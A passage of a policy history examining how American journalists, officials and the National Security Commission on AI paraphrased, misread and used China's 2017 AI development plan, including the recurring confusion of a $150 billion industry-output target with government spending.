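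Other articles often made the error in the headline or opening line, then gave the correct version in the text. Pachal first wrote that China was "willing to bet $150 billion" on AI, and in the next sentence described the same sum as the size of a domestic industry. In October 2017, after Xi Jinping had mentioned AI in his speech to the party congress, the South China Morning Post's *China aims to outspend the world in artificial intelligence* made the error in its headline but had the industry figure right in the text. China Economic Review's *China aims to be AI superpower*, a summary of a Financial Times article, called the target a "blueprint for investing".

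In April 2018, two scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, repeated the mistake in *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (West and Allen, 2018). Their chapter on applications attributes China's rapid progress to "a national goal of investing $150 billion in AI". A few pages later, in the passage on national security, they correctly quote the plan's aim as building an industry worth almost that much. They and their editors seem to have missed the contradiction.

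The following March, Brookings held a panel discussion that included Darrell West, one of the two authors. The published summary, *How the U.S. and China can compete and cooperate on artificial intelligence*, says China "has committed to investing $150 billion". That figure was a target for company output, and nobody in Beijing had promised to spend it. This is the best example from these years of the error that this history's second question addresses, because the summary uses the word "committed".

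Another claim may have the same origin, though this is only a guess. In FedScoop's *NSF and congressional leaders fret declining R&D budget*, Maria Zuber, who chaired the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, said China planned to invest a hundred times more in AI over the next five years than the United States had in 2016. She gave no source. The White House had put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion for 2015. A hundred times that is about $110 billion, which is not far from the output target.

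A spending figure this large should have looked suspicious. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold 2019), a study for Georgetown's CSET, put the Chinese government's reported spending on research and development in all fields at about $63 billion in 2018. It estimated that public spending on AI research that year was a few billion dollars, and closer to ten billion at most. The estimate is rough, especially for the military, but the error would have to be enormous for the larger figures to be right.

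Acharya and Arnold also traced another figure that went through a similar change. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, an Air Force general, estimated that "total spending" on AI systems in China would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She didn't say that this was government money or that it was for research. A year later two commentators set the number beside the Pentagon's planned $4 billion for AI research, as if the two were comparable.

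Reporters made further mistakes about money that had nothing to do with the plan's targets. In March 2018, Breaking Defense's *US Sounds Alarms Over Chinese Tech IP Thefts Espionage* (2018) tied the 2030 goal to "massive investments" across civilian and military uses. Its next sentence gave start-up funding as evidence: Chinese companies had received 48% of the world total of $12.5 billion in 2017. That September, the leaders of a House subcommittee warned that China would soon overtake the United States in total research spending. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, reported this under the headline *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn* (2018). The Next Web (2018) reported the warning as one about *AI* research spending and called 2030 a "deadline". But the Roll Call article gave the American total as $497 billion for 2015, which could not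 have been for AI alone.

Total spending by Chinese governments could still have been large. Gregory Allen, who had helped prepare the transcript of Schmidt's speech, wrote in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that total national and local spending was secret but "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". He pointed to at least two regional governments that had each committed 100 billion yuan. Allen counted all local and national money for the plans, while Acharya and Arnold estimated one year of research spending, so the two accounts don't directly conflict.

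### Kania's case for matching China

Elsa Kania's work is the main evidence that the alarm rested on more than bad paraphrases and that a better translation would not have dispelled it. She had translated the plan, and in testimony to a House committee in July 2018 she described the 2030 goal with some care, as China "declaring" an "intention". Kania (2018) used "premier" for the type of centre. She was still among those who argued most firmly that the United States had to respond.

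She made the argument in Defense One in December 2017, and CNAS published the opening as *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017). Carrying out the plan would involve 15 central agencies and a growing number of local governments, which would put billions into long-term research and draw on companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. China had also been open about the military advantage it hoped to gain. She concluded that the United States had to match the effort or risk being eclipsed in a new round of great-power competition.

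Much of this holds up without Schmidt's wording. "Billions" is consistent with Acharya and Arnold's later estimate, and the involvement of so many agencies suggests that Beijing meant the plan to be more than publicity. But the number of agencies is evidence of activity, and not much evidence of how much money each one had or what it achieved.

Concluding from this that America "must match it" also requires assuming that a coordinated government push produces leadership in AI. Triolo and Webster had doubted this in August. In February, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) noted that the press had emphasized the call to lead the world by 2030, and drew attention to less flashy goals such as regulation. They wrote that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. If those companies were already responsible for most of China's progress, an American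 plan modelled on the Chinese one might copy the wrong thing. Schmidt, though alarmed, said that he didn't want to adopt Chinese policies and wanted America to do more of what it was already good at.

The Chinese may have copied American policy first. The fuller text of Metz's article, *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, compared the plan to the Apollo 11 mission, a comparison Creemers had rejected. But Metz also found the plan "remarkably similar" to earlier reports on the future of AI, and a summary printed with the story in India suggested that American policy documents from 2016 had prompted the Chinese strategy.

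### Lee and Zuckerberg

In 2018, two prominent businessmen argued that China was strong in AI, for reasons that had little to do with the 2030 goal. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing who had once run Google's business in China, published *AI Superpowers* that September. Gradient Flow's *One Simple Chart* says the book describes the two countries' relative strengths, including consumer markets, data and start-ups. Lee argued that the main scientific breakthrough, deep learning, had already happened, and that the advantage was passing to whoever could apply it fastest. He thought China was suited to that stage because it had abundant data and fiercely competitive entrepreneurs. Government support was one of four ingredients in his account, along with data, entrepreneurs and AI engineers.

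A reader could accept all of Lee's argument and still regard the State Council's plan as merely aspirational. The book's title is more closely tied to the idea of a race, since it reduces the field to two powers.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, raised China before the Senate on 10 April 2018. Senators had called him to explain how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Asked about privacy rules, he said that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American firms still had to be free to innovate in those areas or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. A photographer captured his notes, which included a similar reply to proposals to break up Facebook, that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies. His argument was about regulation, and he could have made it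 even if the State Council had never issued a plan.

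## How Congress, the Pentagon and the White House cited the plan

The Trump administration published its National Security Strategy on 18 December 2017, five months after the State Council released the plan and seven weeks after Schmidt's speech. The White House (2017) said that competition between great powers had returned, with China and Russia as the main challengers. It listed AI among the technologies the United States would prioritize, along with gene editing, encryption and new materials, and said that AI was advancing quickly. It did not cite the Chinese plan in that passage or in the pages on the armed forces.

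The passages on China that the China specialist Andrew Erickson (2017) collected in *The Trump Administration's New National Security Strategy* do not mention the plan either. Only one of them mentions AI. In it, the White House wrote that Beijing used data and AI "to rate the loyalty of its citizens to the state". That sentence treats AI as a tool of surveillance and repression, and does not mention Beijing's wish to lead the field. According to the USC U.S.-China Institute, which has compiled these strategies back to Ronald Reagan's in 1987, Trump's 2017 strategy was the first to highlight the strategic implications of Chinese work on AI.

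In the strategy, the White House's main complaint about Chinese technology was theft. It said China and other competitors stole intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars each year. It also promised to strengthen the committee that screens foreign investment, a change Washington was already debating when China's AI plan came out.

### The Pentagon's strategy

The Department of Defense released a public summary of its AI strategy in February 2019. The summary doesn't mention the plan, although the plan had been available in English for eighteen months and Schmidt, who chaired the Pentagon's innovation board, had been quoting it for fifteen. The department warned instead that China and Russia in particular were "making significant investments in AI for military purposes" and that these threatened to erode American advantages, but it gave no figure for either country.

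This is better evidence of an arms race than anything in the Chinese plan, because the Pentagon cited its rivals' military programmes as a reason for its own. But it is evidence only about the American side, and the Pentagon also proposed talks between armed forces to reduce the risk of accidents and misjudgement.

Much of the summary is about ordinary administration. The department wanted AI to predict which parts of an F-16 would fail, reduce repetitive office work and help with wildfires and hurricanes. But in the conclusion it called for "seizing the initiative to lead the world" in military AI, wording similar to the State Council's statement that China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative". By quoting only the Pentagon's last page, a Chinese commentator could have given readers much the same impression of the summary that Washington had of the State Council's plan.

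### The trade case and a briefing for Congress

In March 2018 the US trade representative reported on an investigation of China under Section 301, the part of American trade law that deals with unfair foreign practices. Chinese industrial plans were central to the case. The legal news site JD Supra, summarizing the 180-page report, gave the example of Made in China 2025, the State Council's ten-year manufacturing plan. That plan dates from 2015 and covers ten industries, including robotics, aircraft, pharmaceuticals and advanced information technology, but it does not list AI separately. American trade officials would therefore have had a Chinese plan to object to even without the 2017 AI plan.

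The Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, published a briefing on military AI, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, in April 2018 and revised it several times. Its opening at first described only the Pentagon as developing military uses of AI. The January 2019 edition added "and other nations", and the November 2019 edition kept that wording. This small change presented military AI as an international activity rather than an American programme in the first lines a busy member of Congress would read. The sentence names no other country, so we can't tell from it whether the Chinese plan prompted the revision.

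### The hearing of 7 June 2019

The clearest official citation of the plan comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. Commissioner Thea Lee opened its *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) by describing China's pursuit of a decisive advantage in AI, new materials and energy as a significant threat. As her first example, she said that the Chinese government "has expressly enacted a plan of becoming the global leader in AI by 2030".

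Lee had the date right, and "global leader" was by then a common paraphrase. "Enacted" is less accurate because it suggests a law, which makes the plan sound more like a commitment and less like a target. But it was one verb in a short opening speech, and Lee didn't attach any sum of money to it.

Jeffrey Ding, the first witness, testified that the hype about China as an AI superpower poised to overtake the United States "is not true". He blamed what he called the "AI abstraction problem". People use "AI" for anything from branches of mathematics to swarms of drones, so the term is too vague for comparing countries. Ding looked separately at research inputs and outputs, the layers of the industry from basic software to finished products, and particular fields such as face recognition.

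| Measure in Ding's testimony | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI patent applications later filed in other countries | 4% | 32% |
| Citations of AI papers in 2016, compared with the world average | 15% fewer | 83% more |
| Share of the world's AI workforce, broadly defined | 13% | 26% |
| Share of the world's AI experts, narrowly defined | 2% | 41% |
| Share of open-source AI software, by home of the main developers | 13% | 66% |
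| Share of funding for AI start-ups in 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| Face-recognition patents in 2017 | 900 | Under 150 |
| Military patents for autonomous or unmanned systems, 2003 to 2015 | Under 100 | Over 700 |

The figures are good evidence that China was behind in most of these areas, though not in start-up funding or face recognition. The military figures are the weakest evidence because they stop two years before the plan and, as Ding acknowledged, armed forces don't patent many of their most important systems. None of the measures can show where China would be in 2030, which is what the plan was about.

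Ding also criticised a 2018 white paper by the leaders of a House subcommittee, Will Hurd and Robin Kelly. They argued that China's fast-growing investment in AI put American leadership at risk, but the only evidence they cited was Chinese spending on research and development in all fields. This makes it easier to understand why The Next Web confused AI spending with total research spending.

Like the people he was correcting, Ding read the plan as aiming for something close to sole leadership in AI. He wrote that China "seeks to become the world's 'primary' AI innovation center", and he described the final stage as "achieving primacy in AI innovation". But he doubted whether China could do it. He called the plan's tasks a "wish list", borrowing Sheehan's phrase, and expected parts of the strategy to fall short, as earlier strategies had. China's semiconductor fund, for instance, had spent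 only a fraction of its $150 billion since 2014.

Elsa Kania, who testified about the Chinese military, was much more worried. In her written statement, she described the plan as "catalyzing what has become a whole-of-nation strategic initiative". She wrote that state support amounted to "tens, perhaps ultimately hundreds, of billions" across central and local programmes. She did not specify a currency or period, and a hundred billion yuan was only about $16 billion. She was more cautious when she spoke. She told the commissioners that some estimates put government-backed funds for emerging technologies at that scale, and that a considerable proportion "could be" for AI.

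Ding's and Kania's estimates are so far apart mainly because they measure different things. Ding put government research spending at about $1 billion a year, based on one ministry's plans for strategic AI projects. Kania added up investment funds that combined public and private money and would pay out over many years.

### How far the witnesses disagreed

James Talent, a commissioner and former senator, asked Kania and Ding whether they were contradicting each other. Both said not necessarily. Kania explained that she studied military research, much of which never appears in patents or publications, and that the answer also depended on the time frame. She thought China might have a major talent advantage in ten or twenty years. Ding deferred to her on the Chinese armed forces.

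The third witness, Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET, suggested that Ding had studied China's capabilities and Kania its intentions. Toner said that, on the evidence so far, China was paying close attention to AI but had "not yet had significant success". Kania objected, pointing to hypersonic missiles, which are only partly an AI technology, and to the Chinese military's use of machine learning on satellite images. The panel disagreed somewhat about results, but nobody on it disputed that Beijing wanted to lead.

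The commissioners questioned both sides. Michael McDevitt asked Kania for proof that the Chinese military aimed to surpass the American one. She cited remarks by Xi and by the general in charge of the military's science commission, and a textbook from China's National Defense University that discussed overtaking the leader. She said the leader was "implicitly" the United States.

Roy Kamphausen asked Ding to argue against his own position. Ding replied that new kinds of AI chips might give latecomers an opening, and that China might put inventions to use faster even if Americans kept making them. Another commissioner, Jeffrey Fiedler, recalled that the US government had misjudged how quickly China could modernise its armed forces. That mistake is a serious reason to pay attention to Chinese goals that look unrealistic, although one bad military forecast is weak evidence about AI.

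Kania also gave the commission some evidence of an arms race from the Chinese side. She wrote that Chinese strategists had feared the Third Offset, an American effort to keep a military lead through new technology, and that this fear appeared to have intensified their push to innovate. She added that each military tended to overestimate the other.

The three witnesses knew the plan well and recommended different policies. Ding thought it would be defensible to leave American policy roughly as it was, and warned against making supremacy over China the only goal. Toner wanted easier immigration for AI researchers and more money for basic research. Kania also wanted more support for science, but put greater weight on defence and asked Congress to fund the Pentagon's new AI centre in full.

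### A goal, a forecast, a programme or a budget

Officials and witnesses cited the plan as a goal that China had stated, a forecast of what would happen, a programme already under way, or a budget. A later example comes from *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a monograph by Richard Uber, an Air Force major, for the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers. The monograph covers events to the end of 2020 and carries a disclaimer that it isn't official policy.

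| Text | How it describes the plan | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Kania to a House committee, July 2018 | China "declaring" an "intention" | Goal |
| Lee's opening statement, June 2019 | "enacted a plan of becoming the global leader" | Goal |
| Robin Cleveland, the commission's vice chairman, June 2019 | One of several industrial plans with military-civil fusion as "a key component" | Programme |
| Ding's written testimony, June 2019 | China "seeks to become" the primary centre, and local governments are setting up plans and funds | Goal and programme |
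| Kania's written testimony, June 2019 | A "whole-of-nation strategic initiative" with billions in support | Programme and budget |
| Uber | "called for China to become the world leader" | Goal |

Four of the six texts cite the plan's stated goal, three describe the plan as a programme under way, and one describes it as a budget. None follows Schmidt's speech in presenting it as a forecast that China will lead by 2030. None repeats the press's mistake about the $150 billion, which Ding correctly gives as industrial output.

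The sample has only six texts, half of them from outside experts, who would be expected to be careful. It leaves out most House hearings, the text of the Section 301 report and the body of the Congressional Research Service's briefings. A larger count could change the order. Even so, the people in this sample who cited the plan mostly treated it as a target.

Officials could still get the goal wrong. Uber's first description is fair, but a few pages later he refers to China's "stated national goal of overtaking U.S. leadership in AI". Like Schmidt before him, he presents an inference as something China had stated.

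### Justification and cause

A citation in an official document shows that somebody found the plan useful for an argument. In her speech, Lee cited the plan first, then Chinese materials science, batteries and nuclear reactors, and concluded from all of them that American leadership was no longer secure. The plan helped justify her concern, but she could have made the rest of the speech without it.

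Uber went further, writing that China's announcement in 2017 "is driving renewed competition". He also linked it to the executive order on American leadership in AI that Trump signed in February 2019, with which he thought the United States had "strongly contested" the Chinese goal. The link is possible, since the order came nineteen months after the plan and dealt with the same subject. But in that passage Uber offered no evidence for it beyond the sequence of events, and he added that competition between American and Chinese technology firms had been intensifying for several years.

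A draft of the order, a memo to the president, or the recollections of the people who wrote the order would be better evidence. These might show that officials had proposed something similar before July 2017, or that nobody was interested until the Chinese plan appeared. The lack of a citation is also weak evidence. The Pentagon published only a summary of its AI strategy, and officials there could have studied the plan closely and chosen not to mention it.

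## The National Security Commission on AI: published reports and released papers

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act for fiscal 2019, which became law in August 2018, thirteen months after China released its plan. Eric Schmidt, who had been paraphrasing the plan since autumn 2017, became the commission's chairman. Commentators have often called the commission the American answer to the plan. The dates and the choice of chairman make that plausible, but they don't show why Congress acted.

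### What Congress asked for

The text of the law gives the claim little support. According to NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019), Congress wanted advice on how the United States could advance AI to meet its national security and defence needs. The topics included American competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards. Neither the purpose nor the topics mention China or its plan, although the commissioners could hardly have studied "international cooperation and competitiveness" without studying China. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Yll Bajraktari also left China out when he described the "mission from Congress" as maintaining the American advantage in AI.

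Legislators can have motives that they leave out of a law. Elsa Kania had described the Chinese plan to a House committee a month before the act became law, so some members knew of it. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill for such a commission in March 2018. A June 2019 update to the commissioners, released in the same batch of papers as NSCAI's *US vs China in AI Research*, quotes her praising the commission for its urgency and its backing from government and industry. She didn't mention Beijing, but a remark made ten months after the act is weak evidence of her reasons for wanting a commission.

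American worry about losing a military lead is also older than the plan. The interim report traced the government's response back to the Defense Innovation Initiative of 2014, which led to the Third Offset. Robert Work championed the Third Offset as deputy secretary of defense before becoming the commission's vice chairman. Congress could therefore have wanted a commission on military AI even if the State Council had published nothing. The plan may have made the commission easier to argue for, but calling the commission "the American answer" goes further than the evidence supports.

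### Fifteen commissioners and their advisers

Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Four of the fifteen worked for large technology companies. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business. Christopher Darby headed In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups for American intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie had headed it before him.

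The others came mainly from research and government. Jason Matheny had founded Georgetown's CSET. Steve Chien worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, William Mark at the research institute SRI International and Kenneth Ford at a Florida institute for human and machine cognition. José-Marie Griffiths was a university president. Mignon Clyburn had served on the Federal Communications Commission, and Katharina McFarland had overseen purchasing at the Pentagon. The remaining two were Schmidt and Work.

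The commission also had advisers who disagreed about China. Its list of advisers includes both Kania and Jeffrey Ding, who had given the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission very different impressions of Chinese AI in June 2019. One of the advisers had helped translate the 2017 plan, so the commissioners had access to a careful reading of it.

### Papers from 2019

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, asked for the commission's papers in September 2019 and then sued for them. That December a federal judge ruled that freedom-of-information law applied to the commission, which released documents in batches over the next two years. The documents show some of what the commissioners saw and wrote before the commission published anything.

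NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview*, a set of slides from May 2019, divided technological progress into three stages: creation, adoption and iteration. According to the slides, the United States led in creation because most core technology and new kinds of product still came from there. China was much faster at adoption, which gave its companies huge numbers of users with whom to refine their products in the iteration stage.

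Digital payments were the main example. PayPal, an American company, pioneered them, but payment apps in China handled $12.8 trillion in 2018, against PayPal's $578 billion. The presenter gave three structural reasons for China's speed: it had few older systems such as credit cards to replace, its consumer market was enormous, and its government gave explicit support, for instance by deploying face recognition. A state plan could contribute to government support, but it has little to do with the other two reasons. The United States was far ahead in semiconductors, where the obstacle was the core technology, and China spent more on chip imports than on oil imports.

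The slides list venture capital, market size and a "culture of innovation" among the advantages that Americans could no longer rely on. But the presenter concluded that the two countries needed to cooperate. One slide quotes Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who had supervised arms control talks with the Russians and saw no equivalent channel for AI. The presenter wanted common norms on fairness and privacy first, and on cyber warfare and autonomous weapons later. The presenter warned that without such talks, companies like Apple and Alibaba would set the rules.

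The slides are better evidence of what the commission heard than of what it believed. They don't name an author, and one slide contains the phrase "not clear to me", so they seem to be one person's views. Another slide warns that people can do many things on the Indian payment app Paytm without touching Google. That is a problem for a search company rather than the Pentagon, so parts of the slides also seem to have been written for Google.

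On 2 August 2019 Bajraktari sent the commissioners a draft "beliefs document", which he called a strong foundation for the interim report. Schmidt replied the next day that he expected some of the most innovative uses of AI to appear first in China, because it had few regulations and a large, forgiving market for start-ups (Bajraktari and Schmidt, 2019). This is close to the presenter's point about adoption, and again it doesn't depend on the 2017 plan, which Schmidt didn't mention.

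Several of his comments made the draft less alarming. He disagreed with a suggestion that the United States wasn't leading in genomics. He pointed out that computer-generated training data might reduce the advantage of having a lot of real data, supposedly one of China's great strengths. He argued that the gains from admitting foreign students "broadly outweigh the losses" from any knowledge they took home. He was more worried about chips, noting that the leading manufacturer was in Taiwan, and wanted a national disaster plan in case the United States lost its overseas supply.

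At least one of these points appears in the interim report, where the commissioners wrote that synthetic data would make large stores of real data less valuable, though somebody else may have made the point independently. In a September email, Schmidt praised a newspaper article by the general counsel of the National Security Agency that referred to China's "publicly announced 2030 goal", but that goal was a quantum computer, not leadership in AI.

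*US vs China in AI Research* would be the most useful of the staff papers for comparing the two countries, but it is also the most heavily redacted. It compares six outside studies, including two from Chinese universities, and identifies two conclusions they share. The government blacked out both conclusions and nearly all of the analysis under an exemption that protects internal deliberations. The interim report cites several of the same studies in its endnotes, so the staff's findings may have survived there in some form, but there is no way to tell whether the commissioners made them sound more or less alarming.

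### The interim report

The commission published its interim report on 4 November 2019. The report refers to the Chinese plan most directly on the first page of its main argument. After noting that many countries had published AI plans, the commissioners wrote that China "has declared its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030". They added that this was part of a broader strategy that would challenge America's military and economic position in Asia and beyond.

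An endnote to that sentence quotes the goal accurately from DigiChina's translation and introduces it with "envisions", which suits an aspiration. The main text is a little stronger, because it changes a leading level to "the world leader". It also presents the link to a broader strategy against America as a fact, although the plan never names the United States. Still, "declared its intent" describes a stated goal, and the commissioners didn't repeat the claim in Schmidt's 2017 speech that China had predicted its own dominance.

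The interim report's text and endnotes differ in the same way elsewhere. The text refers to China's "ambitious public commitments to technology megaprojects". "Commitments" is defensible for the AI megaproject, because a named ministry had to run it. But an endnote acknowledges that nobody could say precisely how much Beijing spent on AI research, since estimates ranged from a few billion dollars to tens of billions.

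In another passage, the commissioners wrote that China aspired to social credit systems that would blacklist people based on whom they talked to and what they bought. One article cited in the endnote is headlined "China's Orwellian Social Credit Score Isn't Real". The presenter in May had also told the commission that this picture of social credit was wrong. According to the slides, the real national blacklist was for people who had disobeyed court orders, and local experiments with scoring citizens had so far been inconsequential.

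The commissioners treated a planned sum for chips as certain. They wrote that China's national semiconductor fund was "investing over $100 billion in the next decade", but Ding, one of their advisers, had testified that the fund had so far spent only a fraction of its money.

The report's evidence that America might fall behind came mostly from trends, not from the plan. China's spending on research in all fields had risen thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015 and would pass America's within ten years. Ding had objected to this kind of evidence in his testimony because it isn't specific to AI. The report also cited a more relevant forecast by the Allen Institute for AI that Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 10% of AI papers in 2020, and in the top 1% by 2025.

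From these trends the commissioners drew a forecast of their own. Unless the trends changed, the United States "could lose its status as the primary base" for AI research, development and application in the coming decade. They made the forecast conditional, and they gave a good deal of evidence on the other side:

- American universities were still the top centres for AI research.
- About 80% of foreign students who earned computer science doctorates in the United States stayed there.
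- The country had more than 2,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as its nearest competitor.
- Three-quarters of the world's hundred most promising AI start-ups were American.

They also warned against exaggerating or copying the advantages of authoritarian governments. China's data gave it unsurpassed knowledge of Chinese shoppers, for example, but perhaps of little else.

Schmidt and Work were cautious at the launch too. Schmidt told reporters that China was ahead in face-recognition surveillance and financial technology but not "overall", as FedScoop reported in *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’*. He explained this with the distinction from the May slides, that invention was still mainly American but some technologies might spread faster in China. "We tried not to have a scorecard," Work added, but he did call it a competition that America had to win, "regardless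 of who the competitor is". TechNode (2019), a site that covers Chinese technology, quoted a blunter remark from Schmidt: "We are a pro-America Commission".

The press simplified the interim report much as it had simplified the Chinese plan. TechNode attributed it to the Department of Defense, although the commission was independent. In the Fortune article *Collaborate or Isolate?*, Elegant (2019) counted more than 50 mentions of China in the report. She wrote that the Chinese government invested more in AI than the American government, but left out the commission's doubts about the figures.

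Elegant also reported that the commission wanted the two countries to set standards for responsible AI together. The commissioners had written only that they were considering talks with rivals such as China and Russia on AI safety and the risk of nuclear instability. The scientists and investors Elegant interviewed, most of them based in Hong Kong or China, wanted more cooperation than this. Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology said that American visa restrictions harmed research much more than trade embargoes did.

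### The final report

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) contains the commission's strongest statement about the plan. It says that from 2017 China had set AI goals with specific timelines and "resources backed by committed leadership", and it describes China as already executing a national AI plan and as "organized, resourced, and determined to win". This is much closer to treating the plan as a commitment than anything in the interim report. The timelines and some of the money were real, but the plan contained no budget and no penalty for failure, and the draft's introduction doesn't mention either omission.

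The draft's introduction also returns to AlphaGo. According to the draft, a computer's victory at Go had "shocked other nations into action", but Americans had not reacted in the same way. American commentators had drawn the same lesson from the "Sputnik moment" in 2017.

The commissioners unanimously approved the final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). In the report's opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote, "We take seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States" within a decade. They accurately described China's goal as an ambition, but inferred that the goal was to surpass the United States. They also called China an equal in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications.

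NSCAI's chapter on competition with China, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, instead forecasts that China has "a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States" as the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade. The two sentences are easy to confuse because both concern overtaking America by about 2031, but only this one is a prediction.

| Text | Statement about China or the United States | Type of statement |
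|---|---|---|
| Interim report, main text | China "has declared its intent" to lead by 2030 | Target |
| Interim report, section on trends | America "could lose its status" unless trends change | Conditional forecast |
| Draft final report | Goals have timelines and "resources backed by committed leadership" | Close to a commitment |
| Final report, opening letter | China has an "ambition to surpass the United States" | Aspiration |
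| Final report, chapter on competition | China has "a reasonable chance of overtaking" | Forecast |

The forecast was tentative. "A reasonable chance" could mean 30% or 60%, and the commissioners gave no number. Just before it, they wrote that the leading indexes generally placed the United States ahead, though the gap was closing quickly. They based their concern on the achievements of Chinese companies and scientists, and explained that none of these would matter for national security if China did not have an authoritarian government that threatened American interests. In that chapter's summary, they mentioned official planning only as "a constellation of AI plans" for ministries, universities and companies, which had helped China move faster.

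Elsewhere the commissioners described China as a "declared and committed competitor", in a passage quoted by South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. "Committed" there describes China's determination, but a quick reader could easily take it to mean that someone in Beijing was bound to meet a target. In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners referred to "the race for AI supremacy" and denied that it resembled the race to the moon, but they kept the idea that somebody would win.

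### What the commission recommended

The commissioners were more specific about American policy than the State Council had been about Chinese policy. They supplied draft laws and executive orders along with their recommendations, as NSCAI explained. These are the main proposals from the opening letter and the chapter on competition:

| Proposal | Sum given there |
|---|---|
| Federal investment and incentives for making advanced chips in the United States | About $35 billion |
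| More federal research on AI, open to more researchers | $40 billion |
| Federal spending overall in the coming years, including digital infrastructure | "Hundreds of billions" |
| A Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president | None |
| A Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve to train technical staff | None |
| Armed forces and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025 | None |
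| Regular high-level talks with China on science and technology | None |

Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion a modest down payment. They compared it with the interstate highway system, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 money. Unlike Congress, which funded the highways, the commission could only recommend spending.

The proposed talks with China were meant to find areas for cooperation, such as climate change and disaster relief, and to let each side raise concerns about particular uses of technology. NSCAI also opposed cutting all research and commercial ties, and preferred "targeted disentanglement" in sectors that mattered for security. The commissioners wanted a national technology strategy, run from the White House, to coordinate research, immigration, industry and alliances, but denied wanting a state-run economy or an American five-year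 plan. Their strategy involved less government direction than Chinese planning, but far more than leaving AI to the market.

### Whose interests the commission served

The commission's membership was open to criticism because executives from companies that sold AI and cloud computing were advising the government to buy more of both. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had all competed for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and each had an executive on the commission. According to the released updates, Catz and Jassy belonged to the working group on national security applications. The group on research consisted of Moore, Horvitz and Schmidt, who was a large shareholder in Google's parent company.

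Schmidt's other investments drew the most attention. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. His spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules. Critics also objected to his China-linked investments, which seemed at odds with his warnings about Chinese AI. Defenders of the commission pointed to its ethics procedures and to recusal, which keeps members out of decisions in which they have a personal stake.

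Recusal works well for a narrow decision such as awarding a contract, but less well for a report whose central message is that AI matters enormously and the government should spend far more on it. That message benefits almost everyone in the industry, so a member with ties to it would have to stay out of the whole report.

But financial interest doesn't explain everything the commissioners wrote. Technology companies earned money in China and employed many Chinese researchers, and industry leaders had warned the commission that cutting these ties would be expensive. An investor in Chinese companies would also have had reason to play down the threat. The commissioners nevertheless recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment. Financial interest therefore explains the spending proposals better than it explains the warnings about China, and even the spending proposals could be right on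 their merits. According to the interim report, for instance, the National Science Foundation funded $165 million of core AI research in 2018 and turned away another $185 million of well-rated proposals for lack of money.

### What followed

The commission's advice matched later policy most closely on semiconductors. In 2019 NSCAI recommended continuing and extending controls on chipmaking equipment. About 90% of that industry was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, so the three countries together could deny China the machines. The commissioners insisted that the allies act jointly, arguing that if Washington acted alone, American companies would lose business and China would buy its equipment elsewhere.

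In October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed broad controls on sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, without waiting for Japan and the Netherlands, which introduced their own equipment restrictions in 2023. The result was roughly what the commission had wanted, but the commission had warned against acting alone. Washington was already moving in this direction in October 2019, a month before the commission's interim report, when the Commerce Department put China's leading AI companies on its export blacklist, citing human rights abuses.

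Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, with about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, more than the $35 billion the commission had proposed. Here too, the commission was one of several advocates. Congress had already authorised the chip subsidies in principle in a defence act of January 2021, two months before the commission's final report. Comparing the commission's draft laws with the laws Congress passed is a better way to measure its influence than looking at the order of events. Congress clearly drew on the commission where it adopted the commission's wording, but other people may have persuaded it where it only acted on the same subject.

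The Biden administration did not set up the Technology Competitiveness Council that the commission had proposed, and Congress did not found the proposed Digital Service Academy during those years. American and Chinese officials did meet in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, three years after the commission had proposed regular talks.

The commission's people had more lasting access. Matheny joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, and later became head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. Also in 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue the commission's work, with Bajraktari in charge. These roles put people who had spent two years thinking about competition with China close to the officials making policy. They don't show how much the 2017 plan mattered, since Schmidt, the best known of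 them, had explained China's strength in his August 2019 email without mentioning it.

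## Did the plan create the race framing? Chronology and studies of language

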